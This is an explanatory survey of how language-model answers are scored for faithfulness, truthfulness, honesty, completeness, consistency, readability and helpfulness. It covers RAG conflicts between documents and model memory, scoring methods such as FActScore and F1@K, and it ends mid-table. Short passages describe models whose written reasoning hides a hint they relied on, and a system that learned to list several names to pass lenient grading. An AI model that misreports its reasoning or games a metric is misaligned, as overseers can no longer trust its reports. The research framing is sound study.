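# Trade-offs and overlaps among faithfulness, truthfulness, completeness, consistency, readability and helpfulness in language models

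## What each property means and how it is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, after training on a large body of writing. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports, and they need to know whether the results are good. "Good" can mean several things. An answer can follow its source exactly and still be false because the source was wrong, and a true answer can leave out the fact the reader needed.

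Researchers test most of these properties separately and have no agreed list of them. Sun, Huang and colleagues compared 16 models on more than 30 datasets in *TRUSTLLM*, and they name the lack of universally accepted criteria as one of the main obstacles to judging how trustworthy a model is. A change that raises a model's score on one property can also lower its score on another. It therefore helps to define each property before comparing scores.

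### The properties, with an example of each

An answer is faithful when a text in the model's input supports every claim the answer makes, whether or not the text is true. An answer is truthful when its claims are true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two properties conflict. A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful, because the document supports only the false answer, Mars.

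A model can do well at answering questions about a supplied document and badly at answering factual questions from memory, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, measured both abilities in the same models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the document questions and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. Newer models have since replaced both.

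Honesty means that the answer matches what the model internally takes to be true. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 this was false, but it agreed with everything the model had learned, so the answer was honest but untrue. A model that guesses correctly gives an answer that is true but not honest. *FAITH* (2026) sorts answers into six categories by crossing what the model knows (known, unknown) with what it does (answers correctly, answers incorrectly, refuses). It aims for "known and answered correctly" and "unknown and refused". An "unknown but answered correctly" response scores as fully truthful even though it is a guess. Honesty is awkward to score because the evaluator must first estimate what the model knows.

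Completeness is the share of facts important to the question that the answer states correctly. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report, and gets the reply that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report fully supports this reply, but the reply includes almost none of the report's content.

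Consistency means that the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it or comes back to it later in the conversation. A consistent model can still be wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them label sets of facts as real, altered or invented, five times per set. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, gave the same label all five times on 93.4% of the sets. It labelled nearly everything real and was correct on 36.2% of the sets, compared with about 33% for guessing.

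Readability is how easily the intended reader can follow the text. "Myocardial infarction" is readable for a cardiologist, but most patients would prefer "heart attack". Fluency, which papers measure more often, is narrower and covers only whether the sentences sound natural in their language. Kochelka and colleagues scored fluency and faithfulness separately. In Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers, the largest models averaged 4.85 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 3.53 for fluency.

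Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the asker's purpose. If someone's internet connection is down and they ask how to reset their router, a link to the online manual doesn't help them, however accurate, complete and well written the manual is. Scores from users or judges measure rated helpfulness, which is a different quantity because people can be pleased with an answer that does them no good.

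Finally, explanation faithfulness means that the model's account of how it reached an answer matches what actually produced it. Suppose an experimenter adds a hint to a question, and the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. The explanation may be sensible, but it is unfaithful. *ReFIne* (2025) scores this property as the share of hint-induced switches from a wrong answer to the right one in which the model acknowledges using the hint.

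### Where papers use one word for two things

"Faithfulness" is the most inconsistently used of these terms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes another use, where each step of an argument has to follow logically from the question and the earlier steps. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the word as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", so "Paris" and "Mars" would both be faithful answers to the Olympics question.

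*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "factual consistency" to mean faithfulness to the source document. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses the similar term "factuality consistency" to mean agreement with real-world knowledge. Neither term refers to giving the same answer twice. "Factuality" on its own usually means truthfulness, but both FACTS papers also use it for agreement with a supplied document.

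"Coverage" also has two meanings. Cheng and colleagues say an answer has coverage if it contains the essential facts. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) define coverage as the share of questions the model answers instead of saying it does not know. A model that answered every question with one vague sentence would have full coverage on Terven's measure and almost none on Cheng's.

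Even when two papers define a property the same way, their scores for it may also measure other things. Kochelka and colleagues' faithfulness scale also deducts marks for omitted facts and for writing in the wrong language, so it partly measures completeness. It is therefore safest to read the grading instructions before the results.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Most of the vocabulary for unfaithful output comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a Google study of systems that summarize a BBC news article in one sentence. It defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the article does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and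 How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of an article that reports an earthquake in 2020. Dating the earthquake to 2015 would be an intrinsic hallucination, and adding a sentence about a flood that the article never mentions would be an extrinsic one.

Later writers tend to shorten this to "contradicts" and "adds", but the original is a little looser. One of the intrinsic examples in the 2020 paper describes the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article neither supports nor flatly contradicts.

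An added claim can be true. In the same example, one system dated the London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. To measure how common added claims are, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark every unsupported stretch in four systems' summaries of 500 articles and in the journalists' own one-sentence introductions. Counting only words that all three marked, 73.1% to 79.3% of summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system, as did 76.9% of the journalists' introductions. The journalists were presumably using things they knew that were not in the body of the article.

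In a second round, annotators checked the machine-written summaries that contained hallucinations against Wikipedia and Google Search. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true, and over 90% of its hallucinations were errors. Those systems are six years old, so their error rates are no guide to current models, but the distinction between faithfulness and truthfulness is still used.

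In the second round, annotators had to mark a summary as not factual if it contradicted the article. This rule treats the article as correct, so a summary that corrected a mistake in its article would have counted as both unfaithful and untrue. As a result, the figures include true additions but not true corrections.

Whether a true statement that the source doesn't support counts as a fault in a summary can reasonably depend on the kind of document. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions if they made the summary better, as when background knowledge gives colour and context to a sports report. In *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021), who worked on hospital discharge notes, considered a statement with no support in the patient's records a problem even if it happens to be correct, because the clinician cannot trace where it came from.

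The meaning of "hallucination" has since changed. Bang and colleagues use the word for output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and exclude plain factual errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such mismatched definitions make hallucination rates harder to compare. Studies also use different denominators. Maynez and colleagues counted summaries with at least one unsupported word, while Shing and colleagues measured the share of medical terms in the output that appear in neither the patient's notes nor the reference summary. A summary with one such term among twenty would be a 100% failure by the first measure and a 5% failure by the second.

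### Atomic claims, precision and recall

The most transparent way to score a long answer is to split it into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can look up one at a time, and count how many are correct. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic claims: where she was born, when she was born and how many Nobel Prizes she won.

Two fractions come out of the counting:

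*precision* = claims in the answer that pass the check ÷ all claims in the answer

*recall* = relevant facts that the answer states correctly ÷ all relevant facts

If the sentence had put Curie's birth in 1869, its factual precision would be 2/3. If a biography question called for twelve facts and the sentence gave two of them correctly, its recall would be 2/12. Recall measures completeness. Precision measures faithfulness if the checker compares the claims with the source, and truthfulness if it compares them with the world. Formulas such as F1@K combine precision and recall into a single number.

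Either fraction is easy to raise if you ignore the other. Shing and colleagues observe that a summary made of sentences copied from the source is perfectly faithful by definition but may be irrelevant. They also argue that recall matters more in a hospital, because a clinician can skip a superfluous line but cannot notice a missing one. Min and colleagues report the two scores separately. Their annotators checked each sentence of a summary for errors against the source. They then checked whether each item on a list of "key-facts", short statements of essential information, could be inferred from the summary. In English, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly level on faithfulness, at 87.0% and 86.2%, but about 18 points apart on completeness, at 37.1% and 54.8%.

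Cheng and colleagues found a similar split on questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%, while GPT-5 included the essential facts in 59.9% and avoided contradictions in 64.7%. An answer counted as accurate only if it did both, and the models scored almost the same on that measure, at 46.1% and 44.1%. The combined score is a reasonable summary, but it does not show that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to contradictions and GPT-5 to omissions.

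The weak point of recall is the list of relevant facts, because somebody has to decide what matters, and that depends on the document. Min and colleagues therefore drew up different categories for news, medical papers, meetings and other kinds of document.

### Model judges and human raters

Splitting answers into claims and checking them by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model with grading instructions. Jacovi and colleagues used three judges and averaged the results, partly because models tend to favour their own output. An answer fails if even one informative claim in it lacks support in the document. A separate check rejects evasive answers, which could otherwise score well by saying very little. For example, an evasive answer to a question about why revenue fell in the third quarter might say only that the company faced challenges that quarter.

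A faithfulness score is only as reliable as the model that judges the answers. Jacovi and colleagues compared their judge models with human labels on about 400 answers. With the prompts they finally chose, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that humans had marked as unsupported. These were 2024 models, and the later version of the benchmark uses better ones.

A subtler problem is that a judge's own knowledge can affect its grades. A faithfulness judge is supposed to ignore whether the source is true, and a judge with a reference answer is supposed to grade against that reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second case by replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong one. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, mostly because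 it rejected answers that matched the replacement. The drop disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own belief, which is good evidence that the judge's knowledge was the cause. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so some judges are much less affected.

Kochelka and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem in faithfulness grading, where the truth of the source facts affected the faithfulness score. Their main judge, Kimi K3, scored outputs higher than human annotators did, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale when the source facts were real and by 0.16 when they had been altered. On the same outputs, another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, showed a loss of faithfulness on altered facts more than three times as large as Kimi's scores did. This is a concern for anyone studying the conflict between faithfulness and truthfulness.

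Human ratings are the standard for all these measures, but they are not perfectly reliable either. In Min and colleagues' study, agreement between annotators (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.79 for whether a fact was present in a summary and 0.58 for whether a sentence was faithful. Raters also mix properties together unless told not to. Maynez and colleagues strictly instructed their annotators to mark only hallucinations and not let the summary's general quality influence them.

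The loosest method is preference, in which someone sees two answers and picks the better one. It suits readability and helpfulness, which can't be checked against a list of facts. *ReFIne* uses such comparisons to judge how easy a model's reasoning is to follow. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether the preferred answer was truer, clearer or just longer.

### Four answers to one question

An invented example shows how the scores interact. A leaflet states ten relevant facts about a bridge. The first nine are true, but the tenth gives the opening year as 1931 instead of 1932. A user attaches the leaflet and asks four models what there is to know about the bridge.

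Answer A repeats all ten facts, including 1931 as the opening year. Answer B gives the nine true facts and changes the opening year to 1932 without comment. Answer C gives only two of the true facts. Answer D gives the nine true facts, says that the leaflet lists 1931 as the opening year, and then gives 1932, noting that this date is not from the leaflet.

| Answer | Claims made | Faithfulness | Truthfulness | Coverage of the source |
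|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeats all ten | 10 | 10/10 = 1.0 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| B: corrects silently | 10 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 10/10 = 1.0 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| C: two true facts | 2 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| D: attributes and corrects | 11 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 11/11 = 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

D makes eleven claims because it has two statements about the year, "The leaflet gives 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932." Both are true, but the leaflet supports only the first. A claim-splitter that dropped the words "the leaflet gives" would make the first statement false and cut D's truthfulness to 10/11.

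Most readers would want D, but a strict faithfulness score ranks it below A, which repeats an error, and C, which is nearly empty. The score divides supported claims by all claims, so labeling the added year doesn't change it. Under the all-or-nothing rule of Jacovi and colleagues, D fails, as B does, while A passes. C would also pass for grounding but might then fail the check for evasive answers. Failing D is fair in their benchmark, where the instructions forbid outside knowledge even if it conflicts with the document, but it would be unfair to a user who never asked for that restriction. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a more lenient grading prompt, which lets a model draw on its own knowledge unless the task calls for grounding in the text or the answer clearly contradicts the text.

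Coverage of the source gives A credit for reproducing the source's mistake. Completeness, which counts relevant facts stated correctly, gives A 0.9 and B 1.0, the reverse of the last column. C stays at 0.2 and D at 1.0. None of the columns measures honesty. A's answer was dishonest if its model had 1932 stored but still wrote 1931 as its own claim, and an honest mistake if the model had never encountered the right year.

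The apparent trade-off between faithfulness and truthfulness in the table comes from how faithfulness is scored. D is more truthful than A but scores lower for faithfulness, because the metric also counts claims that D doesn't attribute to the leaflet. If the metric counts only the claims that an answer presents as coming from the leaflet, D scores 10/10 for faithfulness, while B stays at 9/10 because it wrongly presents 1932 as the leaflet's figure. D is then best or equal best in every column. The revised score still needs a truth check beside it, because otherwise a model could add any number of false claims without lowering its faithfulness score, as long as it labelled them as coming from outside the leaflet.

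A true trade-off exists when no available answer is best on both properties, even when each property is measured as intended. Suppose the user wants the facts in a form with one box for the opening year and no room for notes, which rules out D. The model must then choose between 1931, which is faithful but false, and 1932, which is true but unfaithful. If the form accepts a blank, leaving the box empty preserves both faithfulness and truthfulness but makes the answer less complete.

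Even when there is room for D, it gives the reader two dates where one would do. That matters little for a single wrong year, but for a source with forty errors, forty attributed corrections could make the answer hard to read. In that case, better scoring would have removed the conflict between faithfulness and truthfulness, but satisfying both would create a real conflict with readability.

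## When the source is wrong: faithfulness against truthfulness

A model that answers a question about a document can take a fact from the document or from what it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge or memory. If the document is wrong and the model's memory is right, the model cannot give a single answer that is both faithful and true. In May 2024 a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to pages the engine had found, a forum joke and a satirical article.

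Systems like this use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant text and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. RAG supplies facts the model never learned, but it also passes on any errors in that text.

### How two answers compete

A language model gives every possible next word a score and usually writes one with a high score. Suppose a user asks which award John Steinbeck received and supplies a document in which the answer is the Alabama Hall of Fame. The question and the false document come from Pham Van and Tran's tests, but the scores here are invented. Without the document, the model might score "Nobel" at 3 and "Alabama" at 0. With it, "Alabama" might rise to 2 and "Nobel" fall to 2.5. If these were the only two options, the model would write "Nobel" with probability e^2.5 ÷ (e^2.5 + e^2), or about 62%. A slightly more convincing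 document could make "Alabama" the more likely answer.

These scores depend on how well the model knows the fact and how plausible the document is. The benchmark ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests both by altering numbers, dates and names in documents by small or large amounts. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of its findings, that a model is more likely to ignore a retrieved claim the further it is from what the model learned. Models are also more likely to follow the document when their own knowledge is weak. A model is therefore more likely to accept a dose that is wrong by a factor of two than one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

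### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions also matter, though less than one might hope. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) took questions with two or more acceptable answers and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others. They then paired the question with a passage that supported the model's answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, or one that GPT-4o had rewritten to be absurd. For example, if the model's answer is that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative is the planet's gravity and the absurd one is a dance party.

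The same questions were then used in different tasks, including one where the model had to answer only from the passage and one where it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six models tested, did worse on both tasks when the passage contradicted its memory. When it had to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its memory. When it had to use only its memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. Contradictions made little difference when the task was to copy out the relevant sentence.

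Adding an explanation of why the passage was right made models rely on it more. With the explanation, the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 47.2% to 57.4% when it was told to use the passage and fell from 48.5% to 28.1% when it was told to use memory. A firmer instruction helped only a little. Ordering Mistral-7B to rely strictly on its own knowledge raised its score on plausible contradictions from 15.3% to 23.1%.

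These scores measure whether a model uses the source it was told to use, not whether its answer is true. In the plausible cases, both answers were listed as acceptable in the original datasets, so there was no special reason to treat the answer from the model's memory as the right one. To test how following the source affects truthfulness, an experiment needs a correct answer that is independent of both the document and the model.

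### What a fixed rule costs

Pham Van and Tran built such an experiment, called GRACE, from questions with known answers in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question comes with a small set of facts in four versions: correct, missing the key fact, with the key fact replaced by a wrong one, and with both the right and wrong facts. Only the supplied facts change between versions, so any change in the score comes from them. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero, so a system that always answers and is right half the time scores 0.

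They ran existing methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. The "plain reader" in the table below is that model with a prompt that lets it use both the document and its memory. FaithfulRAG is a method for making answers follow the document. GenRead has the model write a passage from memory and answer from that, without reading the document. Astute RAG also starts from memory but then uses the document too. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

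| Method | Correct facts | Wrong key fact | Half correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 70.5 | −63.9 | 3 | 57 |
| FaithfulRAG | 71.4 | −74.1 | −1 | 57 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 16 | 35 |
| GenRead | 1.2 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 64.3 | 17.9 | 41 | 60 |

FaithfulRAG does well when the facts are correct and collapses when they are wrong. GenRead avoids the collapse but gains nothing from a correct document, because it never looks at it. A method that ignores how reliable its documents are has a score that follows a straight line:

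*score = f × (score on correct documents) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong documents)*

Here *f* is the share of documents that are correct. FaithfulRAG's line crosses zero at about 51%, so not answering would score better below that share. FaithfulRAG scores higher than Astute RAG only when *f* is above about 68%. Someone who knows *f* can choose the best method for that value, which works at least as well as using one method for every value.

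One might hope to manage without knowing *f* by letting the size of the disagreement decide. Contrastive decoding is a technique that strengthens the document's influence by comparing the model's word scores with and without it:

*adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it*

With α = 1, "Alabama" in the Steinbeck example goes from 2 to 4 and "Nobel" from 2.5 to 2, so the false answer has a probability of about 88%. A version called AdaCAD sets α by how far the two sets of probabilities differ. But the difference is just as large when the document is wrong as when the memory is wrong. With wrong documents, Llama-3.1-8B's average α was 0.345 on questions it could answer correctly from memory and 0.343 on questions it got wrong.

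For 267 questions that Llama could answer correctly by itself, a wrong document led the plain reader to a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, and it mostly abstained on the rest. With AdaCAD, 69.7% of the answers were wrong. But AdaCAD also scored higher than any other method on Llama when the documents were correct.

### A prior on the document's reliability

Pham Van and Tran's own system adds an explicit estimate, π, of how often an answer found in the documents is right. The operator sets π, and Pham Van and Tran suggest 0.25 for unverified documents, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and 0.9 or more for a curated collection.

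Before the model reads the document for an answer, the system asks it to write short notes about the question from memory. The system does this six times, because learned facts tend to recur across attempts and guesses tend to vary. A small trained program estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reports what the document and its own notes say, and a second trained program estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise abstains. One half is the break-even point, since an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

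The value of π adjusts the odds of any answer that came from the document. The second program learned from data in which one set of facts in four was fully correct, so the adjustment is relative to 0.25:

*new odds = old odds × [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 ÷ 0.75]*

Suppose the program gives the document's answer a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. Setting π to 0.5 triples the odds to 2 to 1 (67%), so the system can give that answer. Setting π to 0.1 cuts the odds to 2 to 9 (18%), so the system must use another answer or abstain.

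Across all four versions of the facts, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. Most of that gain seems to come from the notes. When given a wrong document, Qwen correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer unaided, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. Writing notes first raised this to 67.0%. Removing the notes lowered the overall score by 21.7 points.

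The prior matters less than the theory suggests. When half the documents were correct, setting π to its true value of 0.5 gave a score of about 37, but the table shows that leaving it at 0.25 would have given 41. The two researchers also developed the system on GRACE, so its results there are likely to be better than elsewhere. They tested it on ClashEval only once, with the hypotheses fixed in advance. With Qwen, it beat ten of eleven existing methods and tied with the other, Astute RAG. With Llama, GenRead beat it by abstaining on 62% of the questions, which helps when 89% of the documents contain errors.

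The method helps little when the model doesn't know the subject. On ClashEval's drug-dosage questions, the models were wrong on 56% to 58% of the questions they answered from memory. The system reduced the error rate with Qwen, but no confidence threshold made its answers reliably safe. Across ClashEval as a whole, to keep errors below 5% of the answers given, the system could answer 93% of questions when every document was intact, but only 16% when a tenth of the documents contained errors. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4. Repeating the notes also doesn't catch a mistake the model makes every time. When asked who Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser was, a model answered John Maynard Smith in all six runs, but the correct answer was Niko Tinbergen.

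### How a method can score well on faithfulness and badly on truth

Zhang and colleagues designed FaithfulRAG to fix a problem with earlier methods of making models follow the document, which led models to rely less on memory but misread the document more. On one set of altered questions from the reading test SQuAD, a faithfulness prompt cut wrong answers that came from memory from 16.4% to 9%, but wrong answers that came from misreading the document rose from 7.1% to 14.1%. Total errors fell only from 23.5% to 23.1%.

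FaithfulRAG uses a series of prompts, without extra training. It prompts the model to write what it can about the question from memory, splits the reply into separate facts and uses them to find the most relevant parts of the document. The model drafts an answer from those parts, checks whether they are sufficient, brings in more of the document if necessary and answers again. The facts from memory help find the right passage, but the answer is still meant to come from the document.

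One of the tests was FaithEval (Ming et al., 2025), which checks whether models stay faithful to documents that contradict common knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.6% without the document, 63.3% with it and 79.8% with FaithfulRAG. The 7.6% is low because the answer key follows the document, so a model that answers truthfully from memory gets almost no credit.

Pham Van and Tran ran FaithfulRAG on the same Llama model and graded it against the real-world answer. When the document's facts were correct, FaithfulRAG raised the score from the plain reader's 55.7 to 60.9. When a key fact was wrong, it lowered the score from −19.1 to −66.4. Some of that drop comes from the plain reader's prompt, which let the model say it had insufficient information, and Llama often did. Qwen abstained less, and its drop was smaller, from −63.9 to −74.1. These results don't contradict FaithEval's, because FaithfulRAG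 makes a model better at finding and repeating what a document says. This helps on FaithEval but hurts when the user wants the truth and the document is wrong.

### When to follow the source and when to correct it

Some of these conflicts disappear once it is clear what the user is asking. Someone who wants a summary of a report needs to know what the report claims, and correcting it without saying so would mislead them if they planned to quote or challenge it. If a lease requires 45 days' notice, a summary should say 45 even if most leases say 30. If Napoleon wins at Waterloo in a novel, an answer about the plot should say that he wins. Following the source also makes an answer easier to audit, because a reviewer can check every claim against one text, as Shing and colleagues wanted for hospital notes.

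The argument for correcting the source applies when the user wants to know about the world and may act on the answer. One passage in Sun and colleagues' data recommended treating a toothache by sanding down the decay and applying motor oil, and a model repeated this advice faithfully. GPT-4o was supposed to grade the answer only against the reference, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. That was a grading error, but GPT-4o's objection would have helped a person with a toothache more than the faithful answer.

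The sandpaper case doesn't show that models should overrule documents on health generally. It is an easy case, and the drug-dosage results show how unreliable a model's memory can be on a harder one. Clinical guidelines and other current facts also change, and the document may be newer than the model. A model can correct an old web page if it learned the newer fact in training, but not if the fact changed afterwards. On questions about organisations, including who runs or owns them, Pham Van and Tran's system scored 16.1 points below the plain reader when the supplied facts were correct, because it sometimes used an outdated memory instead. They recommend setting π to at least 0.9 for news, prices, laws and clinical guidance.

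Correction is therefore easiest to justify when the document is clearly wrong about a stable, well-known fact. Even then, if the model does not mention the correction, the reader cannot tell that the document said something else, or object if the model is mistaken.

### Reporting the conflict

A model can instead report what the document says, give the answer it learned in training and point out that they differ. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five recent models do this without being asked. They selected 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then had a language model write a document defending a wrong answer to each. In a multiple-choice test that also included questions from FaithEval and another benchmark, the five models had to write a short justification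 and choose an answer.

Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications mentioned it. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who saw only the justification would miss the warning (a problem related to explanation faithfulness). Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in the justification than in its reasoning. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and still chose the document's answer.

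When Luo and colleagues put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, nearly all responses flagged the conflict for the least plausible documents, but about 25% did for the most plausible. Models rather than experts rated the plausibility, but the pattern is worrying because readers are also least likely to spot a plausible error. In the multiple-choice test, FaithEval's documents misled the models least. Their falsehoods are more obvious, so resisting them is weak evidence that a model will resist a subtle one.

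Models report both sides much more often when the prompt sets aside a place for each. In Pham Van and Tran's system, Qwen flagged a conflict on 76.9% of the questions with a wrong key fact and Llama on 45.6%. With Qwen, wrong answers without a warning fell from 69.2% to 11.1%, and the right answer appeared somewhere in the response 63.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the plain reader. But many of the planted errors were crude, such as naming Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*, so the system would probably catch fewer of the errors that Luo and colleagues used. Pham Van and Tran also did not test whether people read the warnings or act on them.

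Reporting both sources makes answers longer. For the Steinbeck question, the plain reader's answer is four words and the answer that reports both sources is 23. On average, the plain reader with Qwen produced 5 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 0.07 seconds. The step that reports both sources produced 134 tokens, and the whole system produced 2,129 tokens in 5.2 seconds.

It also produces false alarms. Qwen flagged a conflict on 12.7% of the questions whose facts were correct. If 900 out of 1,000 documents were correct, the rates measured on GRACE would produce about 114 warnings about correct documents and 77 about wrong ones, so roughly 60% of the warnings would be false. If only half the documents were correct, about 14% of the warnings would be false. A warning on every disagreement is therefore more useful for unverified web pages than for a well-kept archive, where readers might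 soon learn to ignore it.

Strict faithfulness scores also penalise disclosure, just as they penalised the attributed correction in the bridge example. The penalty is larger in a short answer. The Steinbeck answer makes one claim the document supports and one it doesn't, so it scores 0.5, while an answer that only repeats the error scores 1.0.

A lenient score can create the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the expected answer, so a response that named both the document's answer and the true one could pass whichever one the answer key expected. Pham Van and Tran ran into this problem when an early version of their system learned to prefer long answers that listed several names. Its score with Qwen was 48.9 under a lenient matching rule and 19.2 under a strict one. They now have another model extract the answer that each long response commits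 to before grading, and they measure warnings separately.

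## Accuracy against completeness in long answers

A long answer can score higher under a lenient matching rule because it names more things. Checking every claim can lower its score, because the share of claims that are true tends to fall as a model writes more. But a shorter answer may leave out facts the reader needs. This conflict between factual precision and completeness arises with or without a source document.

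### Why precision alone rewards short answers

Many methods for scoring long answers follow *FActScore*, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. It measures the factual precision of generated biographies by checking each atomic claim against Wikipedia, but doesn't measure what they leave out. A biography that says only "Marie Curie was a physicist" therefore scores 100%, while a full page with 58 correct claims and two mistakes scores 97%.

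A little algebra shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the model could add one more with probability q of being right. The expected score becomes (S + q) ÷ (T + 1), which is higher than S ÷ T only if q is higher than S ÷ T. An answer that is 95% correct therefore loses marks, on average, by adding a fact that is 90% likely to be true. The best strategy is to state the one fact the model is most likely to get right and stop. (Refusing the whole question is the extreme case, which a later section covers.)

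Faithfulness scores can fail in a similar way. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several RAG systems with a system that had no documents. The system without documents scored highest on faithfulness, at 0.978, against 0.893 to 0.902 for the others. The scoring tool checked for claims that contradicted the documents, and this system had no documents to contradict.

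A checker can also penalise true details. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but FActScore counts it as an error because it isn't on Flaherty's Wikipedia page. On 786 claims, FActScore agreed with human checkers 70% of the time. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), searches Google for each claim. It agreed with the humans 84% of the time, but took nearly half an hour and cost about 50 cents per answer. VeriScore (2024) also searches Google, and checks only claims that a search could verify.

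### How true claims can mislead

Suppose two trials have tested a drug. One found that it shortened an illness, and the other, larger trial found no effect. A user asks whether the drug works, and the model describes the first trial accurately without mentioning the second. Every claim is true, so the answer's factual precision is 100%, but the user now believes something that the evidence as a whole doesn't support.

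Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of one-sided answer in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, along with a milder kind that gives minor facts and leaves out more important ones. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) point out in *LongRecall* that a single missing fact can have serious consequences in medicine and law. The reader of the drug answer could look up the trial it describes and find that everything in the answer is accurate. Simplifying a text can cause the same sort of omission, as a later section discusses.

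### F1@K and the choice of K

To give credit for completeness, SAFE comes with a combined score called F1@K. S is the number of supported claims, U is the number of unsupported ones, and K is the number of supported claims that would count as a complete answer. Precision is the usual share of supported claims, S ÷ (S + U). The other two formulas are:

*recall* = min(S ÷ K, 1)

*F1@K* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

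F1 is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an answer scores well only if both are high. For example, a short answer might have 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones, while a long answer might have 40 supported and 8 unsupported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 | Recall at K = 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (10 supported, 0 unsupported) | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
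| Long (40 supported, 8 unsupported) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

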